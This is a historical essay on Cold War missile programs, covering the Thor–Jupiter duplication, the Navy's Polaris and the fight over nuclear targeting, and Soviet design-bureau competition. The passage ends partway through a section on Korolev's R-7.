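Missiles offered the Navy another way to deliver atomic weapons, and between 1945 and 1950 it spent more on developing them than either the Army or the Air Force. One result was Regulus, a cruise missile, essentially a small pilotless jet. It could carry a nuclear warhead about 500 miles, and the Navy put it on submarines and surface ships from the mid-1950s. A submarine had to surface to fire it, which revealed its position. The Air Force had meanwhile developed the Matador, a similar missile with the same type of engine, so the two services were again paying for nearly the same weapon.

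After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman no longer had to choose between the Navy's program and the Air Force's. The armed forces doubled in size and their budgets tripled, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The Air Force eventually received 388 B-36s, and in 1951 the Navy ordered a new supercarrier, named after Forrestal. Carrier aircraft also provided most of the air support for ground troops in the early days of the war. This strengthened the general case for carriers, but it did not settle whether the country needed them for atomic attacks on the Soviet Union.

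The extra money eased the quarrel only while it lasted. As president, Eisenhower tried to hold down military spending. Between 1954 and 1960, the Air Force's share of the budget rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 percent. The Army and Navy both hoped to win back some of their share with ballistic missiles, and *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) links the Navy's decision to develop Polaris to this competition.

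## Thor and Jupiter: two services build the same missile, 1955–1959

In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged Eisenhower to build a 1,500-mile ballistic missile in addition to the Air Force's planned ICBM. The shorter-range missile looked easier to finish, and within a year the government was funding two, the Air Force's Thor and the Army and Navy's Jupiter.

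### How Wilson came to approve both

No rule clearly barred the Army from building longer-range missiles. A 1954 agreement let it build missiles for use against "tactical targets" in its zone of combat operations, but did not limit their range or define the depth of the zone. Deveraux (2021), in *Whose Role is it Anyway?*, blames this wording for much of the trouble that followed. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, wanted only to extend the range of the existing Redstone missile to 500 miles, but he retired in June 1955. Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Germany, led the Army's rocket designers at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama. They proposed a 1,000-mile missile in June and a 1,500-mile one in July.

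Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, was already considering five other plans, none of them from the Army. The Air Force suggested dividing the Huntsville team among the services, but the Army refused. In early November the Joint Chiefs failed to agree on which service should have the missile, so Wilson approved two missiles. IRBM No. 1 would be a land-based Air Force missile. IRBM No. 2 would be an Army–Navy missile for ships that could also serve on land as an alternative to the Air Force's.

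Eisenhower approved the plan in December "with some qualms". He suspected that the plan had taken from August to November because the services were arguing over who would be in charge, and he expected more such arguments. Wilson assured him that the services had settled their differences and that the country would benefit from the competition.

This was incomplete parallel development. The government decided in advance to pay for two missiles but set no date for choosing between them. It also did not decide which service would operate the chosen missile on land. *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, an Army history, describes this as the one major question remaining when the program began. Both services had a reason to hurry, because whichever had a working missile first could hope to keep it.

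### One engine, two ways of working

The two missiles had a great deal in common:

| | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Air Force | Army, with the Navy until late 1956 |
| Planned range | 1,500 miles | 1,500 miles |
| Engine | North American Aviation | The same |
| Guidance | Inertial | Inertial |
| Warhead protection | At first, a metal heat sink | Ablative nose cone |
| Launch site | Fixed | Mobile, in the Army's plan |
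| Main builder | Douglas Aircraft | Redstone Arsenal, then Chrysler |

An inertial system steers by instruments inside the missile that sense its motion, so an enemy cannot jam it by radio. Air friction heats the warhead intensely as it falls back into the atmosphere, so it needs protection. A heat sink is a mass of metal that absorbs the heat, while an ablative nose cone has a surface that burns away and carries the heat away.

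North American had developed the engine for the Air Force's ICBM program. In early 1956 the Air Force agreed to give the Army half of the engines it had scheduled for IRBMs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* (1957). The article was an attack on the Army in a magazine that belonged to the Air Force's supporters, but the shared engine is not in dispute. Sharing the engine made the second missile a much weaker hedge, because a serious engine flaw would have stopped both. The nose cones were a better hedge because the teams tried different solutions.

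The Air Force used private contractors to build Thor, and needed to add only Douglas to those already working on its ICBM. The Army designed and built its first Jupiters at its own arsenal and planned to have Chrysler manufacture the rest. The magazine was unfair to the Army's Huntsville engineers when it dismissed arsenals as isolated and bureaucratic, since Jupiter flew well before Thor did. But because the engineers had developed Jupiter in an arsenal, they later had to redesign it for Chrysler's factory.

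The services also disagreed about how to protect missiles on the ground. The Army wanted to carry Jupiter by road, fire it and move on, while the Air Force preferred fixed sites. General James Gavin, who was responsible for Jupiter's tactical characteristics, argued that Germany's concrete missile bases had not survived the Second World War, but its mobile units had lasted until Allied troops overran them.

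The Army and Navy disagreed about Jupiter's design from the start. The Army had in mind a missile over 90 feet long and the Navy wanted one of 50 feet, so they compromised on 60. The Navy also did not want to handle liquid oxygen on a ship. In April 1956 Wilson let the Navy study solid fuel, and by the end of the year it had left to build its own missile, Polaris, which left the Army without the partner whose needs had justified Jupiter.

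### The 200-mile ruling

Eisenhower doubted that the Army needed the missile. In March 1956 he asked why the Army should have a 1,500-mile weapon when it could not see what it hit. In April Maxwell Taylor, Ridgway's successor, admitted to him that the Army had no clear proposals for using Jupiter, but asked him not to shut the Army out yet. Eisenhower made his opinion plain but left the decision to Wilson.

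The political scientist Michael Armacost wrote the fullest study of the quarrel. As *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy (2020)* summarizes it, the Army wanted to have Jupiter ready before anyone ruled on who should operate it, while the Air Force wanted a ruling as early as possible. The Air Force got its way. In August 1956 its civilian head, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to limit Army missiles to a range of 200 miles, which Quarles thought enough to fire from well behind the front and hit targets 100 miles beyond it. The chiefs again failed to agree and sent Wilson four separate statements.

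Wilson ruled in November that the Air Force would have sole responsibility for operating land-based IRBMs and that the Army was not to plan on operating any other missile with a range of more than 200 miles. He sent the ruling to Congress and released it to the press.

But he did not cancel Jupiter. The Secretary of the Army and General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile agency at Huntsville, pleaded for it, and the Defense Department let them continue in case Thor failed. The Army was now using its own money and its best engineers to build a missile it would have to hand over. In 1957 nearly half its research budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5 percent to new vehicles.

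The ruling decided who would fire the missile but left open whose missile the government would buy, so Deveraux's view that it ended the race seems too generous to Wilson. Medaris still hoped early success would win the order for Jupiter, according to *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A) (1996)*, part of a history of American missiles.

The range limit lasted less than a year. The Army argued that it needed a range of about 500 miles to keep its launchers safely in the rear. Eisenhower was sympathetic, and told defense officials in August 1957 that no service should feel bound by a rigid ceiling. In October he and Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, agreed to let the Army go ahead with a longer-range missile.

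### The leak and the order to choose

Colonel John Nickerson, a missile officer at Redstone Arsenal, fought the 1956 ruling by sending a critique containing classified information to people outside the Army, including the newspaper columnist Drew Pearson. The Army court-martialed him in 1957. He pleaded guilty to security violations and kept his commission. Nickerson won the Army some sympathy as the underdog, which annoyed Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy's anonymous attack on the B-36, by contrast, had discredited the Navy.

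By that summer Wilson had decided that the country could afford only one of the missiles. On August 1 Eisenhower approved Wilson's proposal to combine the two into one program managed by the Air Force. The order also halted production beyond what testing required, and a committee of three was to recommend the final design, according to a National Security Council record published by ICAAD. Wilson wanted a report to the council by October 1.

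The committee's members, whom TIME called "marriage brokers", were Medaris, his Air Force counterpart Bernard Schriever, and William Holaday, Wilson's assistant for guided missiles. Two of the three therefore headed the rival programs they had to choose between. Wilson needed their knowledge but could hardly expect either man to recommend the other's missile. Soviet officials had faced a similar problem when they needed the judgment of engine designers who wanted money for their own engines.

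The Army still acted as if the contest were open. As Wilson gave the order, the Army announced that a test rocket had carried a nose cone through the atmosphere and dropped it intact in the Atlantic, 1,200 miles away. The nose cone contained a letter addressed to Medaris. Army scientists joked that the merged missile would have to be called "Thupiter".

The two camps produced thousands of pages comparing the missiles. A deadline of September 15 passed without a decision, and the committee was still working on October 4, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

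Eisenhower already regretted letting the services run the program. On August 16, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he said that if he could go back five years he would set up an agency like the one that had built the atomic bomb. By February 1958 he regretted not having put the missiles directly under the defense secretary's office. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* summarizes his view: "Personal feelings are now so intense that changes are extremely difficult." Groves had also funded several methods at once on the bomb project, and a missile agency would still have had to choose between designs. But its director could have moved engineers from one design to the other without taking them from a service that regarded them as its own.

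### Sputnik saves both missiles

On October 10 Holaday told the National Security Council that it was too early to choose between Thor and Jupiter, and recommended continuing with both until one succeeded in tests. Eisenhower agreed, and both missiles went into full production. Holaday then told each service to plan for four squadrons, all of which the Air Force would operate.

Air Force leaders called this a waste and asked for more Thors instead. McElroy refused to drop Jupiter, which Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force historian, attributes to overwhelming political considerations. On December 5, Eisenhower and McElroy discussed extra defense money, some of it for the two missiles. Eisenhower attributed about two thirds of the extra money to calming public opinion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

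By February there was also little reason left to keep both missiles as insurance against failure. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* records the argument of George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who chaired a panel of missile advisers. He wrote that the government had started the back-up programs because it was unsure of success, and that it could now be confident in both missiles. He recommended ending Jupiter because Thor was closer to production in quantity, though he did not think Thor was the better missile.

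In March 1958 Eisenhower said he would agree to this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that meeting records that Killian asked whether the defense secretary should carry out studies to put the advisers' proposals into effect, and that Eisenhower said that would be all right. In late April the Defense Department was planning to base three Jupiter squadrons in France. The president could have ordered the program closed, and his defense secretary had issued a blunt order on missiles in November 1956. But Eisenhower only consented to his advisers' recommendation, which was not enough to stop a program that already had a factory and was about to have bases.

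### Did haste show in the tests?

Holaday's *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting* gives the official count for 1957. The Air Force launched ten Thors, of which four succeeded completely, three succeeded partly and three failed. The Army launched seven Jupiters, of which three succeeded completely and four partly.

Thor looks worse, but 17 launches is a small sample. If three failures had fallen at random among them, all three would have been Thors about 18 percent of the time. "Partial success" is also a loose category, and Holaday was reporting to a president who wanted good news.

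Jupiter was clearly ahead in flight tests for most of the year. In May one flew 1,150 miles, which the Army hailed as the first successful American IRBM launch, and Thor had still not matched it by August. McElroy reported in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that Thor made its first completely successful flight with full inertial guidance on December 19, flying about 1,200 nautical miles and landing about three from its target. The Air Force's approach caused more early failures but left it with less work to redo. By February, Thor was closer to mass production than Jupiter, and its production model had been tested more.

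There is good evidence that rivalry made the teams hurry. The historian Robert Watson, whom Deveraux quotes, writes that they raced to produce the first usable weapon to support their services' claims to it. It is much harder to find a test that either team skipped for this reason. Both teams also had orders to finish as early as possible because of the Soviet Union, and Holaday said that the designers had kept the performance requirements conservative to save time. Both teams seem to have asked less of their designs instead of testing them less.

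### What the second missile bought

The plan after Sputnik was for 120 operational missiles in eight squadrons, 60 of each type. Including missiles for tests and training, the government expected to build 272. The Air Force stationed its Thors in England. France turned the Jupiters down, so two 15-missile squadrons went to Italy and one to Turkey. The first missiles in Italy went on alert in July 1960, and the squadron in Turkey became operational in 1962. The United States withdrew the last Jupiters in April 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

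Nobody seems to have worked out what the duplication cost. In late 1955 the Defense Department expected to spend $89 million on IRBMs in fiscal 1956 and $269 million in 1957, but those figures cover both missiles and predate the rush after Sputnik. Kistiakowsky thought the largest extra expense of Jupiter was getting Chrysler into production. Two missiles also required two sets of ground equipment, manuals, spare parts and instructors. Herbert York, who had by then left Livermore to advise the White House, believed the greatest burden apart from money was the talent and attention the Air Force had to devote to preparing for both.

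The second program gave the country a missile that did almost exactly what the first one did. Mobility was the main military difference between the two, and it might have made Jupiter more useful. But the Air Force did not want to operate a missile that depended on the Army's skills, and in November 1958 it told the Army to remove the equipment that made Jupiter mobile. Quarles, by now deputy defense secretary, backed the Air Force. He reasoned that a war with the Soviet Union would be so fast that missiles would have to be fired within 15 minutes, and that moving them would be pointless. The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey therefore stood upright at fixed sites, and their crews needed about 15 minutes just to pump in the fuel.

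The Army's nose cone was probably a better return on the money. Jupiter's ablative design worked, and the Air Force's Atlas ICBM also flew with an ablative nose cone in 1959. But Air Force contractors were studying re-entry themselves and might have reached the same design a little later.

Armacost is fairly forgiving of the duplication, arguing that paying for parallel programs can be defensible when a military problem is urgent, because the teams learn faster. He is more critical of how officials made decisions. In his account, the services bargained as near-independent powers, committees chose whatever nobody would veto, and Wilson did not understand strategy well enough to impose a decision. Another historian, Gates Brown, goes further than Armacost and says the competition improved the American IRBM program.

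Rivalry may have sped up the work in 1956 and 1957, when each team knew that the other might win the order. But it slowed the work at other times. Eisenhower blamed it for the three months lost before the programs began, and in 1957 it kept a committee busy for weeks without a result. Kistiakowsky found that long-range missiles had progressed faster than anyone had expected in 1953 and 1954, and that every major program was likely to produce a working prototype more or less on schedule. These programs included the two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, which both belonged to the Air Force. They competed with each other to some extent, but no other service was trying to take them over. A Soviet threat, plenty of money and top national priority were apparently enough to make a missile program fast.

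### The satellite the Army was not allowed to launch

The government found it much easier to hold back the same Huntsville team in satellite work. In 1955 the Defense Department chose the Navy's Vanguard project to launch the first American satellite and turned down an Army proposal based on the Redstone.

In September 1956 the Army fired Jupiter-C, a lengthened Redstone with clusters of small rockets on top, built to test nose cones for Jupiter. It flew 3,300 miles. With a live fourth stage it might have put a small satellite into orbit more than a year before Sputnik, but Washington had forbidden the attempt, so that stage carried no propellant.

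The Army complained but obeyed. Disobedience would have been very hard to hide, because the rocket flew from a government range and observers around the world could have tracked a satellite. Washington only had to forbid a satellite launch, and it could check the rocket's top stage beforehand. It had no equally simple way to tell whether a missile program was helping the country or mainly helping the Army.

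After Sputnik, the Defense Department let the Army prepare a launch. That winter, Eisenhower wanted both Vanguard and the Jupiter-C satellite program to have the highest priority, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. On January 31, 1958, a Redstone with upper stages put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit.

People blamed the services for coming second. According to a record published by ICAAD, Eisenhower told the National Security Council in October 1957 that he had been asked again the day before how much of the delay was due to interservice rivalry, and that he always denied rivalry was to blame. He had a point. The Army and Navy had competed for the satellite, but the Army did not try to launch one in 1956 because it had orders not to. An open race between them would probably have put an American satellite in orbit sooner.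 Sputnik made the restriction look like a mistake, and the government dropped it within weeks, just as it dropped its attempt to choose between Thor and Jupiter.

The rivalry over large rockets faded when the Army lost its rocket team. McElroy later told Eisenhower that the Army was "out of the space business" and resigned to giving up its missile agency, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The agency would go to either the Air Force or NASA, the new civilian space agency. NASA got von Braun and his engineers, and without them the Army could not build another Jupiter.

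## Polaris and the contest over nuclear targeting, 1955–1962

The Navy joined the Army's Jupiter program because the Eisenhower administration had decided to fund only four ballistic missiles, and the Air Force and Army already had all four. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who had run Op-23 and nearly lost a promotion over the B-36 dispute, became Chief of Naval Operations in August 1955 and wanted a missile for ships. The Air Force refused to adapt Thor for him, so he turned to the Army. Five years later the Navy had Polaris, a missile that a submarine could fire from underwater, and the Air Force wanted control of it.

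### Why the Navy left Jupiter

The Jupiter missile weighed more than 100,000 pounds. According to Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021), a submarine would have carried it in the sail, the tower above the hull, and surfaced to fire it. The crew would also have had to load liquid oxygen shortly before launch. The Navy had reason to fear liquid fuel because in 1949 it had deliberately set fire to a German V-2 on a mock-up of a ship's deck, and the damage was far worse than its engineers had predicted.

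A solid propellant combines fuel and oxidizer in one block, so it can stay in the missile until needed. But the solid rockets available in early 1956 were weak, so the Navy's first design, Jupiter-S, used a cluster of six with a seventh on top and would have weighed about 160,000 pounds.

That summer a much smaller missile became possible. Researchers working for the Navy found that adding aluminum made solid propellant far more powerful. Teller then promised a one-megaton warhead weighing only 400 pounds, compared with 3,000 for Jupiter's. Carson Mark of Los Alamos thought half a megaton more realistic, but the Navy could accept either yield. Each pound removed from the warhead took much more than a pound off the missile, because the rocket needed less propellant to lift the warhead and therefore less to lift the propellant itself.

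The missile also needed an accurate starting position, because its inertial guidance measured only the missile's own motion. Any error in the submarine's position at launch would carry over to the point of impact. The Navy therefore put inertial navigation equipment on the submarine as well, to track its position underwater.

In early 1957 the Navy settled on a design that was less than 30 feet long and weighed 28,800 pounds. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the program, had already told Wilson that a small missile would save about half a billion dollars, because the Navy would need fewer ships to carry the same firepower. Wilson approved a separate program in December 1956. By then the Navy had sided with the Air Force against Jupiter in the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

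### An office outside the usual channels

Polaris began with a rivalry inside the Navy. The Bureau of Aeronautics and the Bureau of Ordnance had both opposed putting ballistic missiles on ships, but once the government wanted one, each tried to control it. In November 1955 Burke bypassed both bureaus by creating a Special Projects Office and putting Raborn in charge. Raborn answered only to Burke and carried a letter from him that gave the missile priority over every other Navy program. He could take money and people from the rest of the service.

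Eisenhower later wished he had set up an independent agency for the country's missiles, and Burke had set up something similar on a smaller scale. It probably helped that Burke acted before either bureau had a ballistic missile of its own to defend.

Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972) attributes much of the office's success to political skill. The office was good at setting Polaris apart from other weapons, winning over possible critics and looking well managed. It became famous for PERT, a computerized method of scheduling thousands of connected tasks. In Sapolsky's account, PERT contributed little to building the missile but helped persuade officials that the office needed no closer supervision.

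The Navy first planned to have Polaris on submarines by 1965, then moved the date up to 1963. Sputnik then led the Defense Department to set a 1960 deadline and triple the program's funding. To save time, the Navy added 16 launch tubes to a submarine already under construction, the USS *George Washington*, which fired its first missiles from underwater in July 1960. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., 1975), a study for the Defense Department, dates the submarine's first patrol to November 15.

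The office met the deadline by lowering the missile's requirements. The Naval Warfare Analysis Group, a team of civilians who advised the Navy, wanted a range of 2,500 miles and a one-megaton warhead, but accepted less for the first version, Polaris A-1, which had a range of 1,200 nautical miles and a warhead of about 600 kilotons. The shorter range left the submarines less ocean to hide in. The designers planned for half the warheads to land within four miles of the target, which was accurate enough to attack a city the size of Moscow but not to destroy a concrete bunker. Later versions reached 1,500 miles in 1962 and 2,500 in 1964.

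The early system was also less reliable than it looked. Many of its warheads corroded, and submerged submarines had trouble receiving radio signals because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The office did almost no research on this problem because an unproven technology might have delayed the whole program. Submarines trailed a wire antenna just below the surface, but it was not very dependable. Burke also wanted crews to listen to news stations for signs of a Soviet attack.

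Sputnik explains most of the hurry, but the analysts had already set a tight schedule in January 1957, months before the launch, because the Air Force was ahead. They accepted a weaker first missile for the same reason. This is fairly direct evidence that a domestic rival made the Navy hurry, although the result was a less capable missile and not, as far as we know, a skipped test. Raborn even paid for a second propellant in case the first one failed. The backup proved better, but too late for Polaris A-1, so the Navy used it in the second stage of the next version.

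### Cities or military targets

In 1949 the Navy had condemned the bombing of cities as unsound and perhaps immoral. Raborn, a naval aviator, at first presented Polaris as a way to destroy air defenses so that carrier aircraft could get through. In January 1957 he told the National Security Council that the missile could destroy heavily protected military targets. The council was not convinced that this would deter an attack, and it gave Polaris a lower priority than the other long-range missiles. That month, Burke took the analysts' advice to aim Polaris at cities, above all Moscow, and to describe it as a deterrent. Raborn disliked the change and in June was still describing Polaris as a support for carriers. By the summer, Polaris had the highest priority.

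The Navy's argument became known as finite deterrence. As Friedman and colleagues explain, the Soviet Union could not destroy submarines it could not find, so American leaders would have no need to fire early for fear of losing them. Polaris was too inaccurate to threaten Soviet missiles, so Soviet leaders would also have less reason to fire early. The United States would need only enough warheads to destroy the main Soviet cities, however many missiles the Soviet Union built.

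The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they could attack, an approach known as counterforce. If it worked, it would save American lives in a war, which finite deterrence could not do. It might also make the American promise to defend Europe more believable, since a president who could only destroy Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones. But counterforce required many accurate weapons, and every new Soviet base or missile added a target.

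The argument over strategy was therefore also an argument over budgets. Admiral Ruthven Libby, Burke's deputy for plans and policy, wrote that a sea-based force should largely replace Strategic Air Command's. Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, wondered why Polaris should not take over the Air Force's nuclear role. Burke was more careful and denied that the Navy wanted another service's role. Eisenhower came to like Polaris but never proposed giving up ICBMs for it.

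### Who would command the submarines

The services planned their atomic attacks separately and knew little of each other's plans. Kaplan (2014), in *Transitional Fossils of the Atomic Age*, quotes LeMay complaining in 1954 that he could not identify a single target the Navy intended to hit in the Mediterranean. LeMay was secretive too. A year later the Air Force's chief of staff scolded him because the latest Strategic Air Command plan available to the Joint Chiefs dated from 1951.

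The Joint Chiefs had set up regional centers to coordinate attacks in wartime, but the centers didn't work well. In each exercise from 1958 to 1960, according to Wainstein and colleagues, there were more than 200 conflicts over when different forces would arrive at their targets. In a real war, the forces could have lost aircraft and crews needlessly as a result.

In December 1958 McElroy asked the Joint Chiefs who should command Polaris. The Air Force proposed putting its own bombers and missiles and the Navy's submarines under a single strategic command, which Strategic Air Command would clearly have dominated. The Navy replied that missile submarines had to coordinate with the other ships and submarines in the same waters, so they belonged under the commanders who already controlled the fleets. The Army and Marine Corps supported the Navy.

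The Air Force tried other ways to make its case. General Thomas Power, who now ran Strategic Air Command, wrote directly to McElroy to ask for Polaris, but the Air Force chief of staff returned the letter unopened and told him to go through the Joint Chiefs. The Air Force also objected that an intelligence estimate of the threat to missile submarines understated Soviet capabilities. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs eventually rejected the objection.

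McElroy left office in December 1959 without deciding. In August 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, imposed a compromise on Eisenhower's behalf. The Navy kept command of its submarines, but the head of Strategic Air Command also became director of a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. This staff, based at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, would write one list of targets and one plan for the opening attack by all the services. Of its 269 planned posts, 219 went to Strategic Air Command and 29 to the Navy.

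Wainstein and colleagues think that the Air Force had a good case for a single command, but that the Navy was too powerful for anyone to make it give up Polaris. They judge that the joint staff met only the minimum need, but that nothing more was politically possible. The United States did not create a single strategic command until 1992.

### The first joint war plan

The staff wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, in a few months. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes how planners grouped nearby bases, factories and headquarters into "target islands" and chose aim points. They then wrote a timing sheet for each bomber and missile so that American weapons would not destroy one another, a problem that separate planning had left unsolved.

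The plan nevertheless called for launching more than 3,200 nuclear weapons at 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries if there was enough warning to launch everything, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The forces on alert alone could have launched 1,706 weapons at 725 targets. The plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a city the size of Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports an official estimate that another 104 million people would have died in China.

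Joint planning must have removed some duplicate targets, but it is hard to say whether it shortened the list, because the services had no combined list before 1960. The staff combined military targets and cities in what planners called an "optimum mix" rather than choosing between the Navy's strategy and the Air Force's, so each service could find its preferred targets in the plan.

Requiring a high probability of delivery also increased the number of weapons. Each extra weapon adds less certainty than the one before, as with parallel development teams. If a weapon has a 60 percent chance of reaching its target, a planner who needs 75 percent must assign two, and one who wants 90 percent must assign three. The Joint Chiefs had set a minimum of 75 percent for delivery, but the plan averaged 85 percent. Planners also designed the plan to use all available forces, so a shorter target list might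 only have meant more weapons for each target.

Admiral Roy Johnson, the joint staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, later said that Strategic Air Command wanted overkill because it brought prestige and justified more forces and a larger budget. Johnson was a Navy officer and not a neutral source, but Kistiakowsky, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, also thought the destruction excessive. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The Marine Corps commandant objected that the plan would attack every communist country on its list, even one that had stayed out of the war. About a third of the aim points lay outside the Soviet Union.

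Power, as director of the joint staff, was unimpressed by the criticism and wanted to keep the existing guidance. The Joint Chiefs changed it anyway, under pressure from Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary. The second plan took effect in August 1962 with five main options, some of which avoided cities. But it required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to Soviet nuclear sites, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. Neither Eisenhower nor McNamara managed to make the plan small, although Gates had forced the services to write a single one.

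### Did rivalry change the doctrine?

Cote thinks the competition had a real benefit. He compares Polaris with Trident II, a much more accurate submarine missile that the Navy first deployed in 1990. Both programs came when American leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons, and both offered a better alternative, but Cote finds that only Polaris led to new doctrine. In the 1950s the Navy and Air Force competed fiercely. The Navy developed Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, and the Air Force then made its own forces harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II the services were cooperating, and the Navy built the missile to complement land-based weapons, which became no less vulnerable.

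Cote tests two other explanations, conflict between civilian and military leaders and bargaining within a service, and finds that rivalry between services fits better. He concludes that civilian leaders can use such rivalry to produce new doctrine, though he describes the link as somewhat weaker in the Trident II case.

The Navy's shift to targeting cities supports Cote's argument, because the Navy adopted the new strategy when it needed to justify funding for its missile. Interservice rivalry gave it a reason to offer something different, but civilians had a large part in shaping what it offered. The National Security Council wanted a deterrent, civilian analysts proposed the strategy, and Burke imposed it on a reluctant Raborn.

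The Air Force's response is weaker evidence. Friedman and colleagues say that Polaris spurred the Air Force to adopt a new doctrine around 1960 of attacking Soviet forces while initially trying to spare cities. But the Air Force had formally approved attacks on Soviet forces in 1954, so only the restraint toward cities was new. Strategic Air Command had also started dispersing its bombers and keeping some on alert in the mid-1950s, well before Polaris was ready. The threat from Soviet bombers, and then Soviet missiles, is enough to explain those precautions.

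Cote's two cases also differ in missile accuracy. Polaris could not hit hardened military targets, so the Navy needed a strategy that did not depend on hitting them. Spinardi (1990), in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II*, points out that Trident II's greater accuracy made it possible to shift to such targets. The Navy might have taken up counterforce in the 1980s even if it had still been fighting the Air Force. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, they can make Cote's explanation plausible but can't show that rivalry mattered more than technology.

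Kaplan traces the Navy's new thinking to two earlier weapons, Regulus and the Sea Master. The Sea Master was a jet seaplane bomber that first flew in 1955 and was meant to operate from coastal inlets. Both weapons relied on being hard to find. Kaplan also sees them as part of the Navy's struggle to win back money and prestige from the Air Force, so his account mostly dates the influence of rivalry a few years earlier.

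Friedman and colleagues, who want a much smaller arsenal, regret that the competition faded. In the 1960s the Navy and Air Force stopped criticizing each other's nuclear weapons and began to argue that the country needed bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together. They think that, as a result, the weaknesses in the case for keeping all three received too little attention.

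## Soviet missile design bureaus compete, 1946–1962

Soviet missile designers competed to supply long-range missiles, and the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped to start that competition. The Soviet Union largely avoided the kind of fight the American services had over who would operate the missiles, because in December 1959 Khrushchev overrode opposition in the Defense Ministry and gave them to a single new service, the Strategic Missile Forces.

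### How Korolev lost his monopoly

Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko had worked together on rockets since the early 1930s. During Stalin's purges the authorities forced each to denounce the other, and both went to the Gulag. After the war they studied German rocketry and then took charge of separate organizations near Moscow. Korolev designed missiles, starting with short-range ones derived from the V-2, and Glushko built their engines. In 1957 their R-7 became the world's first ICBM and launched Sputnik.

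By then Korolev had a competitor in Mikhail Yangel, an aircraft engineer and loyal party member who had been his deputy. In May 1952 Yangel became his boss, as director of the institute that Korolev's bureau belonged to. The two men avoided speaking to each other, and Korolev often sent his deputies instead. In early 1954, according to NASA, Khrushchev told the armaments minister, Dmitri Ustinov, to draw up a plan to dilute Korolev's monopoly. Korolev suggested setting up branches of a Moscow organization, but Khrushchev insisted on independent bureaus. Yangel got one, at a missile factory in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine.

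Another bureau, in the Urals, went to Korolev's protégé Viktor Makeyev, apparently on Korolev's recommendation. It took over naval missiles from Korolev and caused little friction. Yangel's bureau caused more because it built the same kind of weapon as Korolev's for the same customer.

Khrushchev's enthusiasm for missiles then produced more competitors. Between 1957 and 1960 he cut off contracts to most aircraft design bureaus, and several of their chief designers turned to rockets to keep their staffs employed. The most successful was Vladimir Chelomei, who had been building cruise missiles.

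| Chief designer | Bureau | Main products | Useful backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Korolev | OKB-1, near Moscow | R-7 and R-9 ICBMs, Sputnik | Khrushchev at first, Ustinov |
| Mikhail Yangel | OKB-586, Dnepropetrovsk | R-12 and R-14 medium-range missiles, R-16 ICBM | Ustinov, Leonid Brezhnev |
| Vladimir Chelomei | OKB-52, near Moscow | P-5 naval cruise missile, UR-200 ICBM (canceled) | Khrushchev, aviation officials |
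| Valentin Glushko | OKB-456, near Moscow | Engines for both Korolev and Yangel | Ustinov |

### How the VPK chose

David Holloway, whom Siddiqi quotes, wrote in 1984 that the Soviet Defense Ministry might give two or more bureaus the same requirements and pick the best design for development. This was common for aircraft and missiles, though not universal. The procedure looked sensible in principle because paper designs cost little, and in this it resembled the early parallel development that Nelson recommended to the US Air Force.

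Siddiqi describes a "market for innovation" in which many ideas started with the designers, who sent them up to the VPK for approval and then had to persuade the military that it needed them. The designers exaggerated what their systems could do and promised unrealistic dates, because each ran an organization that depended on large contracts. The VPK's leaders were mostly veterans of the missile industry who knew Korolev and Yangel well. They were friendly to such proposals but had very little basis for comparing projects as different as Korolev's modest plan for a satellite that would return photographic film and Chelomei's winged, ion-powered ship for exploring Mars.

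When several designers had powerful patrons, the commission often approved more than one proposal for the same requirement to avoid offending anyone. The officials understood missiles much better than spacecraft and still approved competing missiles, so ignorance alone can't explain the duplication.

The Soviet government could cancel a project when a better weapon was available. In 1954 it had assigned two aircraft design bureaus to develop intercontinental cruise missiles, the Buran and the Burya, as alternatives to the R-7. It canceled the Buran a month after Sputnik, before any launch. It canceled the Burya in February 1960, although test flights had begun to go well. The Burya needed more than two hours to reach its target and flew low enough to be vulnerable to air defenses, while an ICBM would arrive in minutes.

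### Korolev's R-9 against Yangel's R-16

The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at minus 183 degrees Celsius, so the crew had to empty the missile within ten hours of a canceled launch. Fueling took eight to ten hours at best, and an enemy who struck first could destroy the missile on the pad. The pads were also large, expensive and easy to see from the air. The Defense Ministry had wanted about fifty, but the government built four.

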